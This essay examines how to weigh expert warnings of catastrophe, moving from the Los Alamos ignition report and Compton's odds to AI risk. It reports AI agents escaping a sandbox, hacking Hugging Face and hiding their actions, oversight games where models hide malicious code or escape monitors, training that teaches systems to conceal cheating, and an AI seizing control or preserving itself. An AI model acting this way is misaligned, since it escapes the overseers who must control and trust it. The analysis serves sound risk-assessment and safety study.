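In the report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints in part, the physicists wrote that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started." They were more guarded on the last page, where they wrote that some less simple kind of burning might conceivably sustain itself, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They ended by calling for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

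In 1951, before the first test of a fusion bomb, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo LA-602's analysis from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion with a purpose-built accelerator and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Because of secrecy, nobody had told them directly why the numbers mattered, which made it harder for them to lean toward a reassuring answer. In the 1970s, scientists at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, found that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb were at least 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

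The atmospheric ignition case shows the best kind of expert testimony about a catastrophe. The physicists could write down the steps of their reasoning, and other specialists could repeat them and measure the uncertain quantities. This mattered because none of the physicists had ever seen an atmosphere burn, so by Kahneman and Klein's test their hunches about it deserved no special trust. The one serious weakness is that LA-602 came after Trinity, most of the checking came later still, and the report stayed classified until the 1970s.

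### Compton's "three in a million"

Many accounts say that Compton allowed the Trinity test to proceed after calculating the probability of disaster at about three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. In Philip Ball's account in Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, three in a million was a threshold, and Compton would go ahead only if the calculated risk was lower. Horgan, describing the same interview, says Compton calculated the odds as slightly below one in three million. A 2025 paper on AI, discussed below, puts the figure at three in 100,000, about 90 times Horgan's.

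No known calculation produced any of these probabilities. LA-602 contains no probability of ignition, and its safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into one without knowing how likely the assumptions behind it are to be wrong, and by how much. Bethe denied that the physicists had ever thought in such terms. He said that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

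If the number has any basis, it is most likely the highest risk Compton was prepared to accept. That would make it a judgment about policy, on which a physicist has no special authority. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. Compton reportedly said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind."

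### A bomb two and a half times too large

In March 1946, shortly before the United States tested a bomb underwater, Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether it might ignite the ocean. Bridgman was a distinguished physicist, but his field was high pressures, and he admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics. He argued more generally that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what will happen in conditions far beyond past experience.

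He was wrong about the ocean, but eight years later the weapon designers made the kind of mistake he had described. On March 1, 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, they exploded a fusion bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and they had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute. But lithium-7 produced large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) is glad that the physicists were wrong about lithium-7 and right about nitrogen, rather than the reverse.

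Luck was only part of the reason LA-602's conclusion held. An error of two and a half times in the nitrogen reaction would have more than used up its safety factor of 1.6. But the bomb designers had made their best estimate of the yield, which could turn out too low as easily as too high, while LA-602 started from an exaggerated reaction rate so that most mistakes would be on the safe side. It also had further arguments to fall back on if the first one failed. Both calculations came from the same field and the same laboratory, so an outsider would have had to ask how the experts had arrived at each number to see that LA-602 deserved far more trust.

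### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem with expert estimates of very small risks. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is then

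P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the cases in which the argument is right, and the second covers those in which it has a flaw.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

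A one-in-a-thousand chance of error may be generous to the experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Flaws can enter in three places. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model built on it too narrow, as at Castle Bravo. Or someone may make an arithmetic mistake.

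The formula also applies to a claim of impossibility like Bethe's. If the argument is sound, the probability of ignition is zero, so all the risk comes from the second term. If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance of ignition given a flaw must be below three in a thousand to meet a limit of three in a million. That may well have been true in 1945, since a flaw in the argument would not by itself have made nitrogen burn. But the calculation could not show this, because the second term covers the case where the calculation is wrong.

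Independent arguments are the best remedy. If each is enough to rule out the disaster, all of them have to fail before it can happen. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess a risk and a second team attack the assessment. Outside checking can take time even in physics. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it could not destroy the Earth. They repaired the argument and still found the risk negligible.

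### No such calculation exists for AI

The physicists could assess the risk as far as they did because they agreed on the theory. They knew what air is made of, so they could list the reactions that might spread. They used the size of a nucleus to estimate how often collisions could produce a reaction, and well-tested physics to calculate how fast hot electrons radiate. They also agreed that the quantity that mattered was the air's net energy gain, because the reaction would die out if the air lost more energy than it gained.

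AI scientists have no accepted model of this kind. They can describe ways a highly capable system might escape control, but they cannot show that the list is complete. No scientific law sets an upper limit on how quickly such a system's abilities could grow, or a lower limit on how well people would respond. AI scientists also do not agree on a measurable quantity that would separate safety from disaster. Without limits to work from, the worst case is always catastrophe, so they cannot follow LA-602's policy of assuming the worst and checking whether the conclusion holds.

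When an AI scientist puts the risk at 10%, or gives a subjective estimate in a survey, the number does not follow from a theory that colleagues share. Two AI scientists could agree about every experiment on neural networks and still give probabilities a hundred times apart, without either having made a mistake that the other could point to. If Bethe and Teller had disagreed that widely, at least one of them would have made an error in his calculations.

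*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to judge warnings of disaster, includes a reply to this objection. The Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to extract rough and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments. On this view, the difference is one of degree, and there is no alternative to using such rough estimates when doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to listen to AI scientists, but a difference of degree can be very large, so it doesn't follow that their numbers should carry as much weight as a physicist's calculation.

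Ord and colleagues' formula gives some idea of how much doubt about an argument can change a risk estimate. They designed it for tiny estimates, which doubt raises, but they note that doubt also lowers very high ones. Suppose someone argues that AGI has a 90% chance of causing extinction, and a listener thinks the argument has a 30% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, the listener would put the risk at 5%. The total is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 31%. If someone else offers an argument that the risk is only 0.1%, and the listener finds it equally doubtful, the listener ends at about 3.5%, which is 35 times the figure in the argument. Almost all of that 3.5% comes from the listener's own guess of 5%. With a calculation as solid as LA-602, that guess would hardly matter.

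### The Compton constant

Tegmark, who had helped to repair the collider argument, later proposed that AI companies calculate the risk from their systems, as the physicists had done for atmospheric ignition. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent AI. They use the three-in-100,000 version of the story behind the name and call it apocryphal, but they point out that regulators already set numerical limits elsewhere, such as a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per year that a nuclear reactor's core will be damaged. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems and that "they have to calculate the percentage."

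The paper makes a first attempt at a method, applied to scalable oversight, in which a weaker but trusted AI system supervises a stronger one. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. In one game, a model hid malicious code in a computer program and another model looked for it. In another, one model played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, a second played its monitor, and a third decided how the story went. They used the results to estimate how each side's skill rises with a model's general ability.

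They then considered oversight in stages. A trusted system supervises one slightly more capable than itself, which, once it has passed, supervises the next. Every stage has to work, so the probabilities multiply, and three stages that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. For a system 400 points above the first overseer on a chess-style rating scale, a gap at which the stronger chess player would win about ten games in eleven, they estimated these chances of success with the best number of stages:

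| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%, which is close to the failure rates in the last two games.

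These numbers are far from a probability of catastrophe. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified, that the models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and that a simulated escape differs greatly from a real one. The hidden code was often obvious to humans. The models they used are also well behind today's, so applying the results to a superintelligent system requires a very large extrapolation. In the terms of *Probing the Improbable*, the arithmetic may be correct while the model has only a small chance of being adequate, in which case the second term of the formula is much larger than the first.

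A more basic objection to the name is that the chance of losing control of an AI system depends on how its developers train it, how closely they watch it and whether they stop when something looks wrong. It would therefore differ between companies and change with every precaution, whereas the rate at which nitrogen nuclei fuse did not depend on what anyone at Los Alamos decided. Engels and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that if the same gamble recurs at regular intervals, what matters is how long control is likely to last. With a 10% chance of failure each time and one new system a year, the chance of still being in control falls below half after about six and a half years. With a three-in-a-million chance, it would take some 230,000 years. Companies and governments can lengthen that time by taking the gamble less often.

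A company could also choose assumptions that gave it a comfortable answer. NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was worthless. To address this, Tegmark says several companies should calculate the constant by an agreed method, but that would help only if outsiders could inspect the assumptions and look for flaws in them.

Even so, the demand has the clear merit of putting the burden of proof on the builders, as NASA's usual rule did before a shuttle launch. If they tried and failed to produce a calculation that survived other specialists' scrutiny, that failure would be expert evidence about the state of control methods.

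## Three founders of deep learning who disagree: Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, AI scientists can't settle a disagreement by finding the mistake in a shared calculation, so outsiders often judge a warning by the standing of the person who gives it. Few people in the field have higher standing than Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, but LeCun does not worry about that "at all," according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

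*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on how far to trust the three, describes what each contributed. In the 1980s Hinton and David Rumelhart helped popularize backpropagation, which calculates how much each number inside a neural network contributed to an error so that a program can correct it. In 2012 Hinton co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current boom. After his doctorate, LeCun joined Hinton's research group, then led a Bell Labs project to read handwritten checks with convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image. Bengio also worked on the check reader. His Montreal laboratory later introduced attention into machine translation. Attention lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and the laboratory's work on it led to the transformer, the design behind today's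 large language models.

The award is good evidence that all three understand how neural networks learn, but a layperson cannot use it to choose between them because they all have it.

### Hinton: a better way to learn than the brain's

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of his warnings. He changed his mind for a technical reason. He had long looked for learning methods closer to the brain's, and according to a comment on *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he explained that he was working on one of them when he realized that backpropagation was going to beat anything modeled on the brain. He also pointed out that identical copies of a digital network can pool what each has learned, whereas people must pass on knowledge slowly, in words.

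Those are claims about how AI systems learn and how capable they may become, and Hinton is as well placed as anyone to make them. Why a capable system would be dangerous is a separate question, and *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his answer. In his example, someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide that the best way is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would realize that its users wanted a better world to live in, but even it might take control away from people, because being in control makes it easier to get things done. Staying in operation also helps with almost any task, so a system might protect itself without being told to.

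Hinton's evidence is an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hinton said the agents learned to collaborate and hid what they were doing from the researchers.

In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about an Anthropic researcher's view that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton endorsed the figure put to him, saying that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). According to a fuller Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be silly to say 1%.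 He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less.

The two halves of that answer seem to conflict. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, Hinton needs another argument for ruling out 1%, and he didn't give one. A month earlier, he had told CNN that such figures amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar but harsher complaint about Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate, saying that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

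Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). This is the airplane analogy again. Hinton is better qualified to say that nobody can show AI to be safe than to put the risk at 10%.

### Bengio: training that hides the problem

In 2023, Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He said then that he had been asking people for weeks to convince him he needn't worry, and that nobody had.

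Bengio's more recent warnings focus on deception and planning. According to 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese summary of what leading AI scientists said in September 2026, Bengio holds that today's systems are already skilled enough at hacking and persuasion to do serious harm. Recent incidents also showed them carrying out plans over days or weeks, and he expects the danger to grow if they get better at long-term strategy. He suspects that companies' attempts to train bad behavior out of their systems may be hiding it instead, by rewarding systems that cheat without getting caught.

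For example, suppose developers compare 100 versions of a system, of which 90 are honest and 10 cheat. Their monitoring detects 8 of the 10, so they discard those 8 and keep the other 92. When they run the monitoring again, it finds no cheating, but two of the remaining versions still cheat in ways it misses. Real training repeatedly adjusts a single system, but it can go wrong in the same way, because a change that hides the cheating earns the same score as a change that stops it.

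This is expert testimony about control methods. Other specialists can test it by deliberately building cheating into a system, training against it and checking whether the system stops cheating or hides it. Bengio calls for more research on monitoring AI systems' behavior, written reasoning and internal network activity.

### LeCun: the wrong kind of machine

LeCun agrees that machines will one day match people in every domain. He told James Manyika, a Google executive, that there is "no question in [his] mind" about it (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). But he denies that language models will do so.

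A language model learns by predicting the next word, which works because there are a limited number of words and the model can give each one a probability. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, so LeCun thinks that to understand the physical world, a system must ignore most detail and predict only what matters, as an astronomer predicts a planet's path without tracking its atoms. He calls such a predictor a world model. Given the present situation and a possible action, it predicts what will happen next, which lets a system plan for situations it has never encountered. He thinks language models need training for each kind of situation and produce nonsense when a question is too far from that training.

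He supports this with a calculation set out in 杨 (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. The largest models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At three bytes each, that is under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes. That is as much data as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. But this comparison counts raw data, and most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while text is much more condensed. Developers also now train their models on images and on the models' own attempts at problems, so a limit on learning from text alone may not apply to these models.

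LeCun proposes to control AI by building objectives into it. Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports his lecture on systems that would reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe." Such a system would use its world model to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the actions that best meet its objectives. Some of these objectives would be safety rules that the system could not change, such as a rule that a robot must not swing a knife near a person.

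The design would remove one source of worry, because developers would write the objectives themselves instead of hoping that training had produced the right ones. But they could still write them incorrectly, as in Hinton's carbon dioxide example, where the objective leaves out part of what its author meant. The safety rules would also depend on the accuracy of the world model, because a system that fails to predict an injury will not avoid causing it. And nobody has yet built such a machine at anything near human level, so LeCun's confidence in it has no operating record to support it either.

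In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems are not smart enough to control humanity. He expects gradual progress, with no sudden appearance of an all-powerful AI, and said that with proper safety standards AI is safer to build than jet aircraft (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In 2024 he had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

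### Whether they answer each other

Goldman advised novices to notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. The Hugging Face attack is a good case for this check because both sides have discussed it. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed." He considers such incidents totally preventable. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, also blames weak containment and sees no inner drive toward autonomy in the systems, according to 董.

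LeCun and Hinton differ less here than they seem to. Hinton complains that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them. If the agents hacked another company while doing exactly what OpenAI asked, that is an example of what worries him. LeCun's reply covers the escape but not the concealment that Hinton described. It would still be a good reply if better sandboxes solved the problem, but Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Perhaps OpenAI is bad at cybersecurity, as LeCun thinks many AI companies are. Even so, more capable systems will be harder to contain, and he has not explained why companies that fail now should succeed then.

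His other reassurances have similar gaps. LeCun's point that current AI is not smart enough to take over does not apply to the more capable machines he himself expects. Hinton could accept the comparison with jets, because he wants independent evaluators to test AI models and likes to compare this to how American regulators check new medicines.

Hinton and Bengio have not fully answered one of LeCun's objections. Neither has shown that the systems they fear will develop from today's, and if a different design replaces language models, evidence of deception in language models may not apply to it. But LeCun spends much of his time discussing motives instead. He says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push," and he calls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded." Even if he were right about them, that would not answer Bengio's point about training.

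### Their forecasts

All three correctly predicted long in advance that neural networks would work, and held to that view when few others did, but their later forecasts have been less accurate.

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. A decade later hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of reading images and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defense is partly reasonable, because he knew how quickly networks were improving at images. But his forecast was about a profession, and radiologists also advise doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility. Forecasts of extinction likewise depend on much besides the technology. Hinton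 has also underestimated the progress of AI in general, which he said in 2025 had developed faster than he expected (Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

LeCun has repeatedly underestimated language models. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023 language models could answer such questions. In Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), from March 2025, he made several more claims that one can now check:

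| LeCun's claim in March 2025 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models "in their purest form" cannot invent new things | Wrong about the systems that developers have built from them, which have proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades |
| Nobody knows how to build AI agents, except ones that repeat plans from their training | Hard to square with agents that coordinated an attack on another company |
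| There is no way that a "country of geniuses" in a data center will exist within two years | Open until March 2027, but already doubtful in mathematics |

LeCun can point to the words "in their purest form." Today's best systems combine a language model with trial-and-error training and programs that check its answers, and he told Manyika that some systems of this kind are no longer pure language models. But in the same Big Technology Podcast interview he had dismissed such additions as very limited and said they did not produce real reasoning. In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. He has admitted that he was surprised by how well simply predicting the next word worked.

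These failed predictions weaken LeCun's reassurance to the extent that it rests on the limits of language models. They are weaker evidence against his views on control, and they do not show that Hinton's 10% estimate is right. Bengio's warnings are difficult to score because they are mostly about what could happen.

### Interests, and who gets counted

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and that he calls large language models a dead end. He gains if investors believe him, but he was making the same argument years before the company existed, so he probably started the company because of that belief. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop safer kinds of AI, and it needs donors who take the danger seriously. Hinton gave up a position at Google and has no comparable venture, although his warnings have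 made him far more famous. These incentives are not enough reason to dismiss any of the three.

Other prominent AI researchers also disagree. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and is among the most cited scientists in AI, wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer whom *Science* once described as the most influential computer scientist, considers "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and calls the present alarm very harmful (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). The two-to-one majority for concern among the Turing Award winners therefore depends on whom one counts. Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever would make it three to none, and Hinton, LeCun and Jordan one to two. Newspapers settled on the three "godfathers" because they shared a prize, which has nothing to do with how well they represent AI researchers.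 A survey can represent those researchers better.

### Why two warnings may count for little more than one

Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades and worked on the same technology. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Constantin reports that in October 2026 they joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Their reasons are not identical, since Hinton started by comparing backpropagation with the brain, while Bengio now stresses what training may conceal. But they have surely influenced each other.

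To see how much this matters, go back to the listener who starts at 1% and ends at about 5% after one scientist's warning, which had a probability of 50% if the danger was real and 10% if it was not. Now add a second scientist who is equally reliable but who half the time simply adopts the first one's view. If the danger is real and the first has warned, the second will also warn with a probability of

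0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

If there is no danger and the first has warned by mistake, the figure is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The second warning is then only about 1.4 times (0.75 ÷ 0.55) as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, while an independent warning would be 5 times as likely.

| How the second scientist forms a view | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener's probability after both warnings |
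|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25 | 20% |
| Adopts the first one's view half the time | 6.8 | 6.4% |
| Always adopts it | 5 | 4.8% |

If LeCun is as reliable as the others, he has a 50% chance of dissenting if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it isn't, so his dissent is about 0.56 times as likely if the danger is real. With two fully independent warnings, his dissent would lower the listener's estimate of the danger from 20% to about 12%. With the partly copied warnings, it lowers the estimate from 6.4% to 3.7%, which is less than a single warning would have produced. His dissent isn't discounted for influence as the warnings were, because colleagues' influence on each other can't explain why one with much the same training disagrees. It therefore keeps its full weight in this calculation, unless the listener thinks he would have dissented whatever the evidence. His record on language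 models is some reason to think so.

Hinton's public figure can also cause double counting. In 2024 he said that he personally thought the risk was more than 50%, but he gives 10% to 20% in public to account for colleagues who think it is lower. This adjustment is sensible for an audience that will hear only from him, and it resembles the deference to expert consensus that Lewis recommended. But it misleads anyone who combines his figure with his colleagues'. Suppose that Hinton's own estimate was 50%, Bengio's 20% and LeCun's zero. The average is about 23%. If Hinton reports 15% instead, the average falls to about 12%, because his colleagues' doubts are counted twice, in their own answers and in his. Anyone pooling expert opinions therefore needs to ask for the estimate each person had before hearing the others.

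### Does success at building carry over to forecasting?

The best case for giving Hinton, Bengio and LeCun's views extra weight comes from the history of the field. When the three began their careers, most AI researchers favored symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The three kept working on neural networks even from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the approach made little progress. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues that they deserve credit because their predictions came true, and more credit than scientists whose approaches achieved far less.

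But this was one prediction, and all three made it, so it can hardly show that any of them is generally good at forecasting. If a hundred scientists devote their careers to a hundred unfashionable ideas and three of the ideas succeed, the scientists behind those three will look farsighted even if everyone was guessing. The essay also suggests that the three were right for the wrong reason. They chose neural networks because brains are made of neurons, but the networks probably succeed for mathematical reasons that few people understood then. One reader objected that their reason seems a good one, since they imitated the brain because it is so capable and got capable machines. Even if that is right, they predicted only that the method would work, not how it would affect the world. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine"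 in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran.

Another objection is that the pioneers no longer do the most important experiments. The essay counts only one major paper from any of the three in the previous five years, so it ranks their knowledge of the latest models' details below that of the researchers who build them. Bengio in effect conceded this in September 2026, when he said that scientists at the leading companies often see risks months before the public can use a model, and that society needs to hear from them.

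How much access to a company's models matters depends on the claim. A scientist needs access to a particular model to say whether it deceives its testers. But explaining why training can reward concealment requires an understanding of how training works, and Bengio's decades of experience help a great deal with that. People outside the companies are also freer to speak, which is why Hinton resigned.

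The essay concludes that laypeople should give the three more weight than most other sources, but less than they would give a leading expert on most other problems. That seems right for claims about what AI systems will soon be able to do, although LeCun should get less weight than the other two because of his record on language models. On the probability of extinction, it is probably still too much weight. The three share a prize and have overlapping careers, yet their answers range from no worry at all to more than 50%. Their shared knowledge of neural networks cannot explain such different answers.

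## Surveys of thousands of AI researchers

A survey removes the need to choose which famous scientists to count, and it reaches people who would never issue a public warning. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. When the research group AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since then, but the earlier survey also questioned different people and did not offer stopping as an option.

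Both of those results concern policy, on which AI researchers have no special authority. The most frequently quoted survey figures concern the probability of catastrophe and come from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, said in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon. But a year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one of the group's questions to 241 language models and still compared their answers with researchers' answers from 2023. The best-known expert figures are therefore three years old.

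### How the surveys work

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15%) responded. For the 2022 survey, they had invited a random half of the authors from two of the conferences, and 738 people had responded.

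The team tried to keep people's opinions about risk from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress." To attract people with no particular interest in the subject, the team offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent charity donation, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate.

Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short and let the team try different versions of a question on different people. Because the team assigned the versions at random, a large difference between the answers must come from the wording.

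### The extinction questions

Every respondent was asked about the subject twice. They first had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)."

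Near the end, each person received one of three more direct questions. All three began "What probability do you put on" and went on to name "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." They differed in the cause or the period:

| Wording in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
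| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| General question: "extremely bad" outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second question covers fewer possibilities than the first. Its answers should have been no higher than the first question's, but they were. A gap this large between the two means would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same error in other settings, where naming a plausible cause made an outcome seem more likely even though it narrowed the possibilities.

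The medians exaggerate this effect. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in responses can move the median from one to the other. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% on the first wording and 51% on the second, which was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

The general question had a larger effect in the other direction. Respondents had to assume that machines better than people at everything would exist, and they could count other kinds of disaster, so one would expect higher answers than for the direct questions. But the mean was only 9%. Perhaps people gave disaster a smaller share because they also had to assign shares to four other outcomes.

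### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction comes from the 2022 survey. Only the 162 people who answered its question about losing control of AI are behind that figure. Their median answer was 10%, so about 81 people gave at least that figure. Harari and colleagues used the result for their airplane analogy, and it spread as a fact about AI researchers in general.

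The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the slogan in 2023 and pointed out how few people had answered the question. That wording also produced a higher figure than the version about "future AI advances," which another 149 people answered with a median of 5%.

The fact-check was fair, but the slogan had more support than those 81 people's answers. If 162 people are a random sample, the share giving any particular answer will usually be within about 8 percentage points of the share in the whole field. In 2022, 559 people answered the general question, and 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The much larger 2023 survey produced the same medians as before, 10% for losing control and 5% for future AI advances.

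An accurate version of the slogan would be that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad. Retellings tend to omit "something comparably bad." According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines after the 2023 survey were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Nobody knows how much of that 5% is for literal extinction, and Grace concedes that it may be a small part, because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

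### Framing, vagueness and funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer," and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. That assumption affects the general question but is not part of the three direct questions.

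Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers. This is a more serious problem, because other specialists have no reasoning to examine. By contrast, other physicists could check the reasoning in the Los Alamos report on atmospheric ignition, and Hinton and Bengio have at least explained why they are worried.

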